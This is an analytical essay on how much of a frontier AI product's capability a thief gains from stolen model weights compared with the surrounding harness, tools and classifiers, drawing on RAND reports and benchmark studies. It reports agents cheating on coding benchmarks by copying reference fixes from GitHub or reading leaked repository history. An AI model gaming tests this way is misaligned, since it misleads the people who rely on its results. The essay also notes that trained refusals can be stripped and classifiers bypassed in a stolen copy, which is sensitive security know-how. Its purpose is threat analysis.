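# Frontier AI products as systems: what a thief gets from one model's weights and what is left to rebuild

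## What does a deployed AI assistant contain besides one model's weights?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a software product built around a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of writing and code to continue text. More ordinary software around the model supplies it with instructions and documents, runs searches and programs, stores files, picks between models and blocks some requests. Users see a single chat box or coding tool and often call the whole product by the model's name.

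The difference between model and product matters for security. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, often keep the trained model private, and a thief who copies it gets only one part of the product. The value of the theft depends on how much of the assistant's ability comes from the model and how hard the rest is to rebuild.

### What the weights do on their own

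A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with its architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers, they determine its outputs. Running the trained model, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. In its report on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes.

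Inference works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text (four tokens cover about three English words). Given tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the weights θ determine the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ). Serving software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it draws a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit. Then it turns the tokens back into text. Every model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, which limits how long the sequence can grow. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, points out that this limit covers input and output together.

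Nothing in this calculation changes the weights, so a bare model has no memory from one call to the next. A chat feels continuous because software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Anthropic's interface for developers keeps no record between requests by default, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation history each time. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from the invented exchange. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but this record is separate from the weights and expires five minutes after the thread's last request.

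A bare model can't act either. If it outputs a command to delete a folder, nothing happens until another program runs the command. That program is the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), which feeds the model its context, carries out its tool calls and controls when to continue or stop. A tool call is text in a fixed format that the harness recognises as a request to run something, such as a search or a script. Anthropic sells direct prompting of a model, for customers who write their own harness, and a ready-made harness on managed infrastructure.

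### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "find last quarter's figures and chart them" into an assistant that can access the company's files. Products order the steps differently, and some skip a few, but a typical path looks like this.

A router may first choose which of several models gets the request, often to avoid using an expensive model for an easy question. The harness then assembles the text the model will read, which ends with the employee's seven-word message. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the product places before the user's message, goes near the front. Codex, whose harness OpenAI publishes as open source, also adds definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands may run), rules on when to ask the user for permission, and the folder and command shell in use. Part of the assembly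 happens on OpenAI's server, out of the customer's reach. According to Bolin, the server arranges the opening items and adds its own system message, while the software on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the tool list.

The weights hold nothing about this company's last quarter, because a model's knowledge stops with its training data. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) attributes developers' need for search and retrieval partly to this lack of timely information. It also gives access control as a reason, which matters more in an office. Training exposes a model to its whole dataset at once, so a product that must answer only from the files one employee may open needs something outside the model to enforce that limit. Here the retrieval component finds a spreadsheet the employee is allowed to open and puts the relevant rows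 into the context.

The model then runs and outputs a tool call containing a short script that draws a chart. The harness runs the script and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the script failed because a column had an unexpected name, the context now includes the error message, and the model can correct the script on its next attempt. The loop continues until the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call. According to Bolin, a single request could set off hundreds of tool calls.

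Many current models also write out private reasoning before they answer, and the harness can keep that reasoning in the context from one step to the next. Customers see little of it. OpenAI returns it to the Codex harness as a short summary and an encrypted block. Anthropic leaves the reasoning field empty unless the customer requests a summary, but still bills for the reasoning tokens. In one of its examples, a one-letter answer is billed as 32 tokens.

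Each step resends everything before it, so long jobs require a lot of computation. If every step adds k tokens, the model processes k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, which grows with the square of n. Prompt caching lets the server reuse its earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to n. An early version of Codex lost this saving simply because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction, so that work can continue within the context window.

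A classifier may screen the chart and its caption before they reach the employee. Classifiers are separate models or checks that screen inputs or outputs and can block or redirect them. Sales figures should not trigger one. When a request to one of Anthropic's models ends in a refusal, the response includes a field with the policy category, and the company's documentation explains how to retry on another model.

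### Models and compound systems

In February 2024, Zaharia and colleagues named such products "compound AI systems" on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. They defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which can include several calls to models, retrievers or outside tools. An AI model, in their terms, is just a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token in text. One of their examples was ChatGPT Plus, which combined a language model with a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator, and the model's output determined when to call each one. They also reported that colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval and 30% chained several steps together. They argued that engineering around models would produce many of the best results,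 alongside bigger training runs. Coding agents such as Codex have since made compound systems an everyday product.

The boundary between model and system shifts, though, as models learn to do things that once required added components. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these components as ones that manipulate data in ways the model did not learn, but it also gives several examples of abilities that models learned later. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of wording prompts and led to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason that way without special prompting. Developers can also train a model on tool calls so that it uses particular tools well. A thief who takes a current model's weights therefore probably gets some abilities that a thief in 2023 would have had to add separately.

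With that caveat, the parts of a present-day product sort roughly as follows.

| Component | Adds capability, saves cost or restricts use? | Inside the weights? | Can customers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Adds capability | Yes | Only its outputs |
| Trained refusals | Restrict use | Yes | Yes, when they occur |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Add capability, also restrict use | No | Partly; anyone can read the ones bundled with Codex |
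| Harness | Adds capability | No | Sometimes; Codex's code is public, while a hosted harness runs on the developer's servers |
| Tools such as a shell or web search | Add capability | No, but skill in calling them can be | Mostly |
| Retrieval and stored data | Add capability, also enforce access rights | No | The results, seldom the machinery |
| Helper models, such as an image generator | Add capability or save cost | No, each has weights of its own | Sometimes |
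| Router | Mainly saves cost | No | Often not |
| Retained reasoning | Adds capability | The model produces it, the harness keeps it | As a summary, if at all |
| Prompt caching | Saves cost | No | Its rules, in developer documentation |
| Compaction | Adds capability on long jobs | No, though a model may write the summary | Partly; OpenAI's version includes an encrypted item |
| Input and output classifiers | Restrict use | No | Usually only their effects |
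| Monitoring of usage | Restricts use | No | Rarely |

The last column is the least certain. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, warn that an interface can hide layers on top of a model, such as content filters, and that the underlying model can change without notice. Outside testers can therefore easily misread a product, for example by mistaking an answer blocked by a filter for one the model couldn't give.

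### The theft, and why RAND worries about weights

In the simplest case, a thief copies the weights of one model and no other files. The thief has competent engineers and the hardware to run the model, but lacks the system prompt, harness code, router, helper models, search index, customers' documents and classifiers.

The hardware is a real expense, even if the scenario assumes the thief has it. Solaiman and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that Meta, its developer, has published the weights for anyone to run. It needs at least 8 Nvidia H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, and 12 at its original precision with the full context window. The 12 chips alone cost about $300,000, which many companies and any state could afford.

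RAND judged in 2024 that even a thief who takes only one model's weights gets the most important asset, because the weights are the product of all the costly inputs to a model: computing power, training data and refinements to the training method. GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million and Gemini Ultra's nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights doesn't need to assemble those inputs, only the architecture and enough computing power for inference. RAND put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

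In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the RAND report's lead author was slightly more cautious. Nevo said that a thief can't always fully infer the architecture and also needs some understanding of machine learning, but called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. Neither list includes the vocabulary that maps text to tokens, which a thief would also have to find or reconstruct. Open-weight releases usually ship it as a small separate file. Nevo added that a thief is glad to lose some of the missing parts. A developer can't monitor a model that someone else is running, and the thief can remove trained refusals with a little further training.

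This comparison between stealing weights and training a model from scratch is hard to fault, but it doesn't compare the stolen model with the product. RAND left the confidentiality of source code out of its scope and was writing about a year before OpenAI launched the Codex command-line tool. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), holds that a frontier weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability". It also lists scaffolding and harnesses among the techniques that improve a trained model's output, and treats those techniques as an asset separate from the weights. Both claims can be true, but then the capability that comes with the file should fall somewhat short of the product's. If scaffolding is relatively cheap and straightforward to implement, as the report holds, the shortfall wouldn't last long, though the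 report did not set out to measure it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, puts its long-run emphasis less on controlling models than on controlling what turns them into harms.

The size of the shortfall is an open question. It can be measured by the recovered share, which is a model's score under a harness the thief could build divided by the same model's score in the full product. If a model solves 50% of a set of tasks in its developer's product and 40% in the thief's substitute, the recovered share on those tasks is 80%. The share will vary by task. It would be close to zero for charting a company's figures without the company's files, but might be 100% for a self-contained mathematics problem. It can also exceed 100%, because the full product scores zero on a dangerous request it blocks, while a stolen copy without the classifier may answer.

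Nobody has published that ratio for a real theft. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time leaking permanently, but no test seems to have compared a leaked copy with a full product running on the same weights. The evidence has to come from related cases: the same model tested under different software, open-weight models used by outsiders, the leaked source code of a coding agent, and outsiders' copies of product features.

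## How much of an agent's score comes from the software around the model?

Public tests of AI agents usually credit a score to a model, although a harness always helped to produce it. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H on a fixed set of tasks. In this notation the recovered share is

recovered share = B(M, H_thief) / B(M, H_product)

with the thief's harness on top and the developer's own below. At high scores this ratio can hide a practical difference. A drop from 98% to 96% leaves a recovered share of 98% and yet doubles the number of failed tasks, so it helps to compare failures as well.

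### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, a programming test from the data company Scale AI, gives an agent a real code repository and a written request, such as to fix a bug. Hidden tests then check the agent's changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites two scores for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5: 45.9% under Scale's standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. A thief who could build nothing better than the standard harness would have a recovered share of 45.9/55.4, or 83%. The stolen copy would fail 54.1% of the tasks, compared with 44.6% for the product, which is 21% more failures.

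The arithmetic is more reliable than the scores. Zhang and colleagues took both scores from a leaderboard kept by Morph (2026), which sells a search add-on for coding agents and so gains if customers believe that harnesses matter. The lower score comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which gives it a margin of 3.6 points either way. Scale Labs allowed the agent 250 turns with no cost limit. The higher score appears in a chart by the software company Quesma (2026), which labels it as self-reported. So the two scores seem to come from different testers, who may have set different limits.

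Those limits could matter a lot. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a page on the score aggregator Wizwand, lists another pair of runs from February 2026. Opus 4.5 solved 51.6% of the tasks under SWE-agent, apparently the harness Scale used, and 50.2% under mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program from the same project. An aggregator is weak evidence, but if those runs are sound, the recovered share rises to 91–93%, and over half of the original 9.5-point gap had little to do with the choice of harness.

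OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired edition. If no harness can solve the broken tasks, the recovered share stays at 83%, because excluding them changes both scores by the same factor. But the failures on the remaining tasks become 24.1 against 14.6 per hundred original tasks, which is 65% more failures, compared with 21% more in the raw scores.

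Other defects raise scores, and can do so more under one harness than another. During their repairs, Dan and colleagues caught a frontier model copying reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up once they blocked the site. Web access can therefore raise a harness's score without making the agent a better programmer. Morph describes a related flaw in mini-SWE-agent, which left each repository's full history, including the eventual fix, where the agent could find it. SWE-agent had hidden this history. A user who tested 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent reported that the agent exploited the flaw in 21% of them. The 83% is therefore a rough figure for one model, and from the evidence I think the true share is somewhat higher.

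### Splitting the variation between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim than one pair of scores could support. They imagine a grid with a row for each model and a column for each harness, and split the variance of the scores in it, meaning the average squared distance from the overall mean:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The first term measures how far apart the models' average scores are, with each model averaged over all the harnesses. The second measures how far apart the harnesses' average scores are, with each harness averaged over all the models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which is large when a harness helps some models much more than others.

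They claim that, for models of similar ability, the harness and interaction terms together outweigh the model term on long tasks, where an agent has to call tools, recover from errors and manage its context. Drawing on control theory, they argue that because a model relies on the harness for its memory between steps, error recovery is a property of the harness that a better model can't supply. This seems too strong. Even a simple harness that appends each error message to the context gives a capable model what it needs to try again. How often the model then succeeds depends on its weights, so whether the harness dominates has to be measured.

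One experiment measured the effect of the software around the model, called the harness, by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three different harnesses. It used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, with two runs for each combination of model and harness and a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness kept the whole history, offered every tool with long descriptions and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarized old steps, retrieved the relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full harness added self-checks, detection of repeated actions, output validation and a way to roll back to an earlier state.

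| Percent of tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. Separating it out with the formula above attributes 88% of the variance in the nine scores to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction.

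The experiment is a fair test of the claim within its stated scope, but the result depends heavily on that scope. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that lay within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, so a small model term was likely from the start. The minimal harness is also poor by design. Without it, the harness term falls from 16.7 to 6.7 squared points, though it still far exceeds the model term. They also count six out of nine possible changes in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one solved attempt out of 200.

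The logs are more useful than the ratio for assessing the thief's position. Under the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but used up their 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness improved scores mostly by catching bad patches before the agent submitted them. All of this is ordinary engineering that gave the models no new knowledge. A thief who built only the improved harness would get 86% to 98% of the full harness's score, depending on the model. Trying all nine combinations cost the researchers $216 in model fees.

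### Larger gaps outside programming

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public collection of agent runs in web browsing, scientific work, customer service and programming, with many models tested under more than one harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group used it to compare how much models and harnesses account for differences in performance. They first predicted each score from the benchmark (the set of test tasks) and the price of the run, which together accounted for roughly half the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

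Holding price fixed probably understates the model's contribution, though, because better models tend to cost more, and part of their advantage is then counted as an effect of price. A second problem, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of their comparisons set a harness designed for one benchmark against the same general-purpose harness, in which the model acts by writing Python code. Any weakness in the general-purpose harness therefore makes harnesses in general look more important, and it does appear to be weak at some tasks. On a 50-task programming sample cited by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% under SWE-agent and 34% under the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. A competent engineer who saw losses that large would switch to a free alternative.

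Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of runs from the same leaderboard with a different statistical method and got a less clear result. Across the nine benchmarks, they found about an even chance that scores vary more between models than between harnesses. They found an 84% chance that the harness matters more than the model for which tasks an agent solves. Two harnesses may therefore fix nearly the same number of bugs but different ones.

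They also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The estimate was 0.15 (uncertainty range 0.004 to 0.58) for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, and 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Most benchmarks were tested with only two or three harnesses, and the ranges are wide, but these two don't overlap, so how well harnesses agree depends on the kind of task.

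Even when harnesses agree on rankings, the loss from a bad one can be large, because a harness that took 20 points off every model's score would leave their order unchanged. CORE-Bench Hard, for example, had the best agreement on rankings but also the hundredfold differences in cost that Gundlach and colleagues saw.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, avoided some of the problems of leaderboard data by running a controlled experiment on general-assistant work. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace tested five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, under three harnesses. In the first, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it plays a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, it writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

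Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, had the largest gap. On the harder questions it scored 56% under ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap leaves out runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface; counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but concluded afterwards that they do not. The gaps for the three Anthropic models on the harder questions were 26, 22 and 28 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

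However, ReAct also had different tools. It used a web browser that the agent had to operate page by page, while the other two harnesses used a search tool, often the model provider's own. Starace names this as a limitation. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions differed by about 1 point, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3 and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, by 26. The stronger Anthropic models therefore seem less sensitive to how the harness organizes the work. Opus 4.7 may have scored so much lower under ReAct because it lacked a good search tool, which is a more specific problem for a thief than lacking a clever harness. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, unlike many current products, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

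### Competent harnesses on repaired tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* contains the strongest evidence that the harness matters little. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, removed 89 of the original 731 public tasks and repaired 391 others. They then ran three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on the remaining 642 tasks under three generic harnesses, which are made to run any developer's model. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files.

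GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between its best and worst harness, and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied by 7.5. Dan and colleagues also found that the task accounted for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model and harness shares are much smaller than the 88% from Zhang and colleagues, partly because the two calculations use different data. Zhang and colleagues used average scores, which removes the differences in difficulty between individual tasks. Dan and colleagues used the results of single attempts, where difficulty and luck account for nearly all the variance. If we count only the variance due to the model, the harness and their interaction, the harness accounts for 9% and the model for 80%, which is still nearly the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result.

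GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks under every harness, so a better harness had little room to raise their scores, which limits what this experiment can show. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the harness, and Inkling between 21 and 32. Inkling's gap is large but comes from few tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 under every harness, so the choice of harness made little difference to it even on these tasks.

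Smaller comparisons are consistent with the low estimates. Morph reports a test by the Belgian research centre imec, which ran two open-weight models on its own hardware, much as a thief would have to. It tried Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Pi as harnesses on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Scores stayed between 44% and 52%, a spread of five tasks, while the computing cost for one of the models doubled under two of the harnesses. On the older SWE-bench Verified, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% to 79% under three generic harnesses. Anthropic itself reported 80.9%, which would put the recovered share at 96% or more. However, the same source lists Sonnet 4.5 at 68.4% to 76%, so scores can differ noticeably even between well-known harnesses.

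### Why the results conflict

The table gives the ratio of the weaker score to the stronger one for some of these comparisons. The stronger harness is the developer's own product only in the Opus 4.5 row, so only that ratio is strictly a recovered share.

| Model and tasks | Weaker harness | Stronger harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 50 programming tasks, cited by Zhang and colleagues | General-purpose, 34% | SWE-agent, 68% | 50% |
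| Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions, from Starace | ReAct with a browser, 56% | Planner, actor and rater with search, 84% | 67% |
| GLM-5.1, 100 programming tasks, from Zhang and colleagues | Minimal, 52.5% | Full, 65.5% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro, from Morph | Scale's standard harness, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% | 83% |
| Inkling, repaired SWE-bench Pro, from Dan and colleagues | Pi, 84.1% | OpenCode, 91.6% | 92% |
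| Kimi K3, same tasks, from Dan and colleagues | Pi, 96.0% | OpenCode, 97.7% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions, from Starace | Plan first, then act, 82% | Planner, actor and rater, 84% | 98% |

Much of the conflict comes from how good the weaker harness was in each comparison. In the top three rows, it either lacked something important, such as a good search tool or any way to shorten its history, or suited the tasks badly. The bottom three rows compare harnesses that people might reasonably choose between, and the losses there are mostly small. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to cause the large losses, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came within about a point of their best scores with mini-SWE-agent, which is about as plain as a working harness can be.

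The tasks also differ. Fixing a bug in a self-contained repository requires little beyond a command line, which current models can use. Browsing a live website or answering a question from scattered sources depends on what the harness can show the model and which actions it allows, so the software can fail in more ways.

Budgets probably explain some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps, while Dan and colleagues set no step limit and gave the models 50 minutes and a context window of a million tokens. With the larger budget, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi, at similar accuracy. A wasteful harness is more expensive to run, and under a tight budget it also solves fewer tasks. The thief in our scenario has enough hardware to run the model and could often make up for a wasteful harness by using more computing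 time, at least for work without a deadline.

### The thief's question is about one model

Even if these studies agreed on the harness's share of the variance, we couldn't use it to measure how much a thief loses, because the share depends on which models are compared. Suppose one harness always scores 10 points higher than another. If the two models tested both average 50%, the harness accounts for all of the variance. If they average 20% and 80%, it accounts for under 3%. A thief who has only the worse harness loses 10 points in both cases.

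The share also treats the harnesses in a study as though a thief would get one at random. In fact the thief can try several and keep the best, so the relevant quantity is

max B(M, H) / B(M, H_product), taken over every harness H that the thief can build or download

where M is the stolen model and no other. Poor harnesses in a sample have no effect on this number, because the thief would drop them after a few trials. That is why I would put more weight on the bottom half of the table than on the 88% from Zhang and colleagues, for programming at least.

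The best harness for one model can be a bad choice for another. In Starace's study, a harness that plans first and then acts gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro its highest score on the harder questions and Haiku 4.5 its lowest. A thief therefore can't just copy the harness that works for a popular open-weight model, but can test different harnesses directly on the stolen model.

The denominator is harder for outsiders to measure. Most of the experiments above compare generic or purpose-built harnesses with one another, so they would miss any advantage found only in the developer's product. Developers can train a model inside the harness they ship, which might give the combination an advantage that outside software doesn't reproduce. Testing for this requires running the same model in both kinds of harness under the same limits, as the evaluation organisation METR has done for Claude Code and Codex.

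## Does a model perform worse outside its developer's own software?

It might, if its developer trained it inside the product harness. That training adapts the model to the harness's tool names, edit formats and ways of shortening the model's history. A thief gets these adaptations with the weights, but they work best with software that the thief doesn't have. Tests of how much this matters have given very different results, even for the same model.

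### Training inside the product

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in agent, explains how it used the method in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It gave the model a programming problem and ran a group of G attempts. Each attempt i earned a reward Rᵢ, mostly for correct and concise code, and Cursor compared that reward with the group's average:

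Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G

Training then changed the weights to make the choices in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ was positive and less likely if it was negative.

Each training attempt is a series of tool calls and their results, so the reward depends on the harness as well as the model. Cursor trained its model in the harness it ships. The model edited files, ran commands and searched code with the same kinds of tools that customers would have, and Cursor ran a second copy of its servers for the tools that needed them. Some rewards concerned the product's own features. For example, the model lost reward if it made a to-do list and left items unfinished. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the company cares about software engineering "inside Cursor and inside Cursor only".

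Cursor also trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries for compaction. The reward for the final result applies to these summaries too, so training discouraged ones that left out something important. Cursor found that they led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than summaries from a separate prompt. Someone who stole Composer 2 would get this skill, but would still need a harness that prompts for summaries in a form the model was trained on.

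OpenAI is similarly open about its Codex models, which it tunes for coding agents. They edit files with apply_patch, a tool that applies changes written in a fixed format. The *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends using OpenAI's exact version of the tool, because OpenAI trained the model on that format. OpenAI also trained the model to follow instruction files named AGENTS.md, which Codex inserts near the start of the conversation. Other tools, such as semantic search, can work but need "more tuning and experimentation". Even sensible-looking prompts can conflict with the training, and a model asked for an upfront plan or progress updates may stop before finishing the job.

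This training also covers compaction. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its history, in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The OpenAI guide describes summaries by outside harnesses as a weaker version of compaction.

*Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a harness that performed noticeably worse with GPT-5.x models until its developers added the apply_patch editing tool for them, while keeping its usual editing tool for Claude and other models. Vaughan also estimates that a custom harness can get 80% of the way to the official tool's performance by using OpenAI's API and apply_patch, but this seems to be a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

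For Codex, the fix is easy because OpenAI publishes the patch format and the rest of the harness. If a harness is unpublished, a thief could probably learn some of its conventions from the stolen model with some trial and error, for example by prompting it without specifying an edit format and seeing which one it uses.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR compared product harnesses with generic ones by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in its ReAct harness and for GPT-5 in another, Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

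METR's ReAct harness runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. In Triframe, also from METR, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out only the best one. Codex also runs a simple loop, but its file-editing tool is more sophisticated than ReAct's. Claude Code can start extra agents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code have much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses, and their developers had optimized them for their own models. METR hadn't tuned either of its harnesses to one model family.

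METR checked whether the differences could be luck using the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The generic harness may therefore have been slightly better for GPT-5, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The products may have needed more tokens to do their best work. METR allowed 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

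METR names other limits. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI tuned for Codex, which might be much better at using that harness. METR's researcher doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain could matter. The software that connected the products to METR's tests was also still rough. For instance, it disqualified some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, until METR rescored them. Prompts that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have raised the products' results moderately.

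The transcripts also suggest that the tests were a poor fit for the products. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. People usually check on these products during a task and could have corrected mistakes like that.

Even so, this is good evidence against a large loss. METR's earlier, less formal trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 found no major improvement over its own harnesses. Neither did a trial of Codex for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which partly fills the gap left by GPT-5-Codex. The choice of generic harness was also fair to the thief. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the generic harness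 that suited its model better. However, a near-even split of bootstrap samples doesn't prove that two harnesses are equal, and the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

### AgencyBench and the advantage at home

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same Claude model got very different scores depending on the software it ran in. The study tested six models in its own harness, in Anthropic's kit for building agents (which grew out of Claude Code), and in OpenAI's equivalent. Each score is the percentage of criteria that the agent's work met.

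| Model | Researchers' harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' harness and 71.3 in Anthropic's software. Li and colleagues report this gain as 20.5%, but it is 20.5 points, a relative gain of 40%. A thief with only the researchers' harness would recover 71% of the score the model reaches in Anthropic's software.

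The gain could come from a better kit or from a better fit between the kit and the model, and the other rows help separate the two. Opus 4.5 scored 24.2 points higher in Anthropic's kit than in OpenAI's. The three open-weight models, none of them from Anthropic, also scored 7 to 11 points higher there. If their gains show how much better the kit is in general, the fit with Opus 4.5 accounts for the remaining 15 points or so. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse in Anthropic's kit, so it isn't better for every model. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 may have trained them to work in Anthropic's kit, in which case their gains also come from fit.

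GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, but this is a much weaker test of whether a model does better in its developer's own software, because the kit is a general toolkit for building agents rather than the Codex harness, and GPT-5.2 isn't a Codex model.

The biggest problem is the small sample. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on only ten of the benchmark's 32 scenarios and give no uncertainty ranges. Each scenario is a chain of up to five tasks in which earlier results affect later ones, so an early failure can lower several scores at once. If the ten scenarios count equally, two of them going from zero to full marks would raise the average by 20 points. By comparison, METR's main set of software tasks alone had 69 families of related tasks.

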